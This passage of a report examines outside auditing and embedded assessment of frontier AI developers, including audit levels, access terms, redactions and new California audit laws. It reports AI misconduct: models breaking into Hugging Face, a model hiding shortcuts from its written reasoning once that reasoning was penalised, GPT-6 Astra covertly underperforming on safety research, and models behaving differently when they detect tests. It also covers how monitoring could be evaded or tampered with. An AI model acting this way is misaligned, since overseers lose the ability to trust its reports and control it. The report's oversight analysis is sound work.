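No existing type of firm had all the skills needed for a compliance review. The large accounting firms knew how to do compliance work but had little experience of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research knew the models but had not done compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggested combining the two.

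### Four levels of assurance

A broader proposal came from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Their auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry. They describe four levels of assurance and give rough costs, which they call highly uncertain:

| Level | Time and access | Could detect | Could miss | Cost |
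|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with remote access to the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
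| 3 | Several years, with access to all models and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with several audit teams and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

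They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

Level 2 is the first at which an auditor could say much about whether a company followed its framework, because at level 1 the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. In one sample conclusion for level 2, auditors reproduced the company's internal evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one model. That would be good evidence that the company followed the procedure for that release, and some evidence that it carried the procedure out well.

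Auditing an AI developer is in one respect easier than inspecting a nuclear plant, because an auditor could examine every major release decision instead of sampling. A developer may make only a dozen such decisions in a year, while a plant has many thousands of welds. But the auditor may miss whatever lies outside those decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can assess the flagship product correctly and still misjudge the company, which may also run riskier models internally or customise them for particular clients.

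A company can also change the product after the audit, for instance by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool, much as later work at Vogtle could spoil a correctly approved cable. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, and they also want continuous automated monitoring to detect such changes.

The costs are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. But a level 2 audit costs at least as much as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so the penalty alone gives a company little financial reason to commission an audit. Customers or insurers might give it a better reason. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more auditing, although the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

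### Objections to outside review

Companies worry most that a reviewer with access to security documents or model weights could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That count is not specific to reviewers, so it does not show how risky a review would be. Banks and defence firms already manage this risk with supervised reading rooms, logs of which files a reviewer opened, and limits on what each person can see.

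Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. This would protect the secrets, but the auditor would rely on a summary that might omit the one odd entry in a log.

Compliance with vague commitments is harder to judge. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, which no conduct could violate. They recommend replacing such clauses with conditional ones that specify what will trigger the consultation. They would also let reviewers report that they could not determine compliance. The NRC similarly called some past inspections at Midland "indeterminate".

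But the company writes its own framework. SB 53 penalises it for breaking a commitment but does not require the commitment to be precise, so a cautious lawyer might advise making the next version vaguer. New York's demand for more detail may partly counteract this.

Another objection is that reviews become a formality, with staff behaving well only while the reviewer is there. The NRC's inspectors had this problem when their clothing made them easy to spot. Homewood and colleagues suggest timing some reviews to coincide with major releases, when the extra care staff take under review would do the most good. Reviewers can also rerun a few tests they choose themselves, so that tidy paperwork is not enough to pass.

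Staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also hide problems by discussing them without leaving a record. A deliberately falsified log, like the test reports at Creusot Forge, could pass most of these checks. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys and private interviews. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to let the relevant staff report concerns anonymously inside the company, and by protecting employees from retaliation if they go to the attorney general.

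The company usually chooses and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has a reason to please it. California addressed this in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They apply to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, which seems to include checking whether it followed its framework under SB 53.

According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards and describe the audit's limitations. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work in California.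 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order moving the opening of the register forward to 2027.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. The audits remain voluntary. If someone sues a company over harm caused by a model, the fact that it had an audit is relevant but not conclusive.

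Under a bill in Congress, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), licensed outside organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and governance are adequate. Newsom's order also gave a state agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether outside verifiers should check frameworks and risk assessments, and whether some of them should work on site at the companies. The agency was also to consider extending incident reports to cover loss of control, which might have made that summer's breakouts reportable.

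## AI developers: outside assessors with inside access

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let a few outsiders work inside the company and read some of its private files. Outside evaluators who work this way are called embedded assessors, and their access may come close to an employee's.

On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside assessors inside access. In an essay calling on the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for assessors. Both companies also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which AI companies agreed to independent assessment.

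### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving inside access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, the six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

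Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six assessors as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds the architecture because assessors may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it when the risk justifies doing so. The six work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

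METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

These terms do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers told that an "independent evaluator" has reviewed a model therefore need to know the evaluator's tier as well as its name.

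### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
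- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.
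- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment for early 2027 that would come closer to such a check, because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

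The terms are easiest to compare for the three teams that have the most published detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert controls | The quality of OpenAI's own tests |
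| Whom they can talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff OpenAI has approved | Staff OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can withhold | Three named categories | Material it cannot technically provide, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns | Anything outside the agreed models and documents |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and a rule on what staff say | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

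OpenAI has promised Apollo that it will not withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of a published assessment, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish facts that only employees know, such as whether staff skip a step that the written procedure requires. The Hung Hom inquiry obtained this kind of evidence when an engineer testified about why staff had stopped filling in the inspection forms.

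Under the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

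OpenAI also wants time to act before an assessor publishes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors included time for it to fix what they found. OpenAI's November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke a commitment, since publishing that finding would not help an attacker.

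Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's September pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to meet other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the extent of access, because Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

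OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

### Money and bargaining power

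METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations and some public money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR reported in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment.

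Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed evaluators, but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

An assessor that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the company's permission to get inside. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's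 talks with some evaluators had progressed. Even if the final terms are good, the companies could have ended the negotiations, and the assessors had no legal right of access.

### Bank examiners without the bank examiner's powers

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. A large bank knows more about its risks than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early.

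Bank examiners differ from the AI evaluators Amodei proposed in September mainly in their legal power. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, the banking law scholar Julie Andersen Hill explains that examiners can make a bank stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thought evaluators would look much like an internal compliance department if the company chose them, controlled what they saw and could ignore their conclusions.

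METR's position at Anthropic is somewhat stronger than that of a compliance department, which, unlike METR, cannot publish its findings over the company's objections. But the two are legally similar. The resident inspectors at Vogtle worked for an agency that could stop the company from loading fuel. METR is closer to Torrey Pines Technology, the outside firm that Edison hired at Byron to review equipment from a doubtful supplier.

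An assessor without enforcement powers can still give evidence to someone who has them. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, said evaluators have no veto but can force a company to make an informed decision before release.

Hill acknowledged that bank examiners have failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks. An embedded assessor who shares an office with the people under review also risks growing too close to them, and has to worry about whether the company will renew the invitation.

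Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Large banks, by comparison, get whole teams of examiners, who rotate.

### What earlier reviewers saw

METR had already reviewed several company risk reports from outside. For its first review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by models, in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the next, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions, which is useful because readers cannot judge these themselves. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

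In May 2026, METR was more critical of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research. METR had seen five passages that the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, which it lists. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in its own research that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

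For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one, but the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Because METR assessed the companies rather than a particular product, it could consider models they were using internally but had not released.

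Outside reviewers had little time to review the most serious incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit went to OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first got two days there and eventually six.

The published staffing allows rough estimates of the hours, assuming that people worked full time:

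| Review | Staff and time | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal monitoring, published March 2026 | One person, three weeks | 120 |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring, July–August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | 240 |
| Hugging Face incident | Three people, six days on site | 144 |
| AI research at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Equivalent of 2.5 people, eleven weeks | 1,100 |
| Apollo at OpenAI, planned | Six people, four months | 4,000 |
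| METR at Anthropic, if it lasts a year | Six people | 12,000 |

Nine NRC inspectors spent 480 hours at Midland in one week of 1981 and still missed the misrouted cables. Hours are a poor measure of coverage, but the totals show how much larger the new arrangements are than most of the earlier reviews.

After the second exercise in the table, METR and Redwood Research published only a broad summary of the weaknesses they found, and they had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

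### The November assessment of Anthropic

By early December, neither METR's embedded team at Anthropic nor OpenAI's four assessors appeared to have published a report under the new agreements. The closest thing to such a report is an assessment that METR began at Anthropic in August. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this assessment was separate from the embedded team.

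METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, but used free access to Anthropic's models for much of the data analysis.

They estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but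 said this was substantially uncertain.

The interviews and staff polls gave a much higher figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. The two figures measure different things, because a company can do each task faster and still have to wait for experiments. An assessor who had only the employees' impressions could easily have overestimated the overall speed-up.

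METR could state its main conclusions freely, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The concern about helping other developers is serious, since faster development was the risk METR was assessing. But readers have to trust METR's judgment much as Congress had to trust the NRC's on Seabrook, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

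METR's companion review more directly addresses whether Anthropic kept to its framework. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

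In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's critics had only public documents. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive internal data, so its disagreement with Anthropic carries more weight. METR still could not settle the matter, because "plausible" leaves room for Anthropic to disagree and no authority has to choose between them. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stands in relation to its policy.

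### Records that models write

AI models now write some of the records that assessors read. These records include a model's written reasoning as it works, its account of what it did, and summaries of other models' work. Assessors also use models to review this material, because there is too much for a few people to read.

The team investigating the Hugging Face incident acknowledged that it "had to heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its members, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A person who reads only an agent's summary will probably miss anything important that the agent left out.

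The written reasoning has a different weakness. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An assessor who relied on the reasoning would have gone from missing about one shortcut in nine to more than one in three, while the record appeared to show a large improvement.

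Docking construction inspectors' pay for every defect they recorded would discourage them from recording defects. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning could similarly teach it to leave things out, so an assessor interpreting that reasoning has to know whether training ever did this. Apollo is to see OpenAI's records of training interventions, which may help. One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

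A model's work can also be worse than it appears. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research and did not disclose this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as improving AI capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If an assessor used such a model to search a company's files for safety problems, it might report finding none only because it had not searched thoroughly.

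An assessor could test for this by planting known problems in the files. If the model found ten out of ten, the assessor could say with 95 per cent confidence that it finds at least 74 per cent of similar problems (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). This works only if the model does not detect the test, and earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect one.

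The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report also included a review by Claude, which could read internal Slack channels, documents and code. Claude can read far more than six people can, and may notice contradictions they would miss. But it belongs to the model family whose risks the report assessed, so its agreement is weak evidence of safety. Bechtel's quality control department was in a similar position when it rechecked cables that its own inspectors had passed.

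Records that a separate system makes automatically, such as a list of the files a model opened, are safer to rely on because the model does not write them. They can be trusted only if the model cannot alter them or switch off the recording. In October METR argued that companies should therefore protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

### Making the access compulsory

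In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading developers to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The proposal addresses much of Hill's objection to the September plan, because the government could act on what evaluators found.

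OpenAI's experience is a good argument for a legal duty to give outside assessors access. Altman promised employee-like access in September, and two months later the company offered something narrower without breaking any rule. A law could set the minimum access and stop a company from choosing only the assessors or subjects it liked. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Outside investigators had been invited to examine one of them closely, the Hugging Face breach.

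A law could also reduce the harm from redactions by requiring developers to show the redacted evidence to a regulator with its own duty of secrecy. The regulator could then check METR's reasoning and act on it. Anthropic may be right that the public should not see how it speeds up research, but that does not justify withholding the evidence from such a regulator. At present, Transluce's complete report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than leaving it with the managers under review, but the committee is not a public authority.

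David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Hill had raised a related concern that bank supervision is expensive and can favour large firms that can afford it. A law could avoid most of this problem by covering only the largest developers, as the strictest parts of SB 53 do. It would be harder to stop big companies from shaping the details in their favour.

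Some people who want stronger regulation distrust Anthropic's role in writing it. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that a leaked draft bill, which the company had shared with Congress, would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces his criticisms. According to Tom's Hardware, others fear conflicts of interest like those in accounting and want governments to do the regulating instead of private auditors.

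The practical objections are stronger. There is no agreement on what assessors should see or how they should report, so a detailed law passed now might lock in poor methods. Few organisations can do the work, and METR is involved in most of the reviews published so far and in both companies' new arrangements. If it misunderstood something, several assessments could be affected at once.

More assessors would also mean more ways for secrets to leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring assessors from working at two laboratories at once. The second measure would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage of assessors. The first could discourage staff from speaking freely,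 so a law that required it would also need to guarantee private interviews, which METR has asked for.
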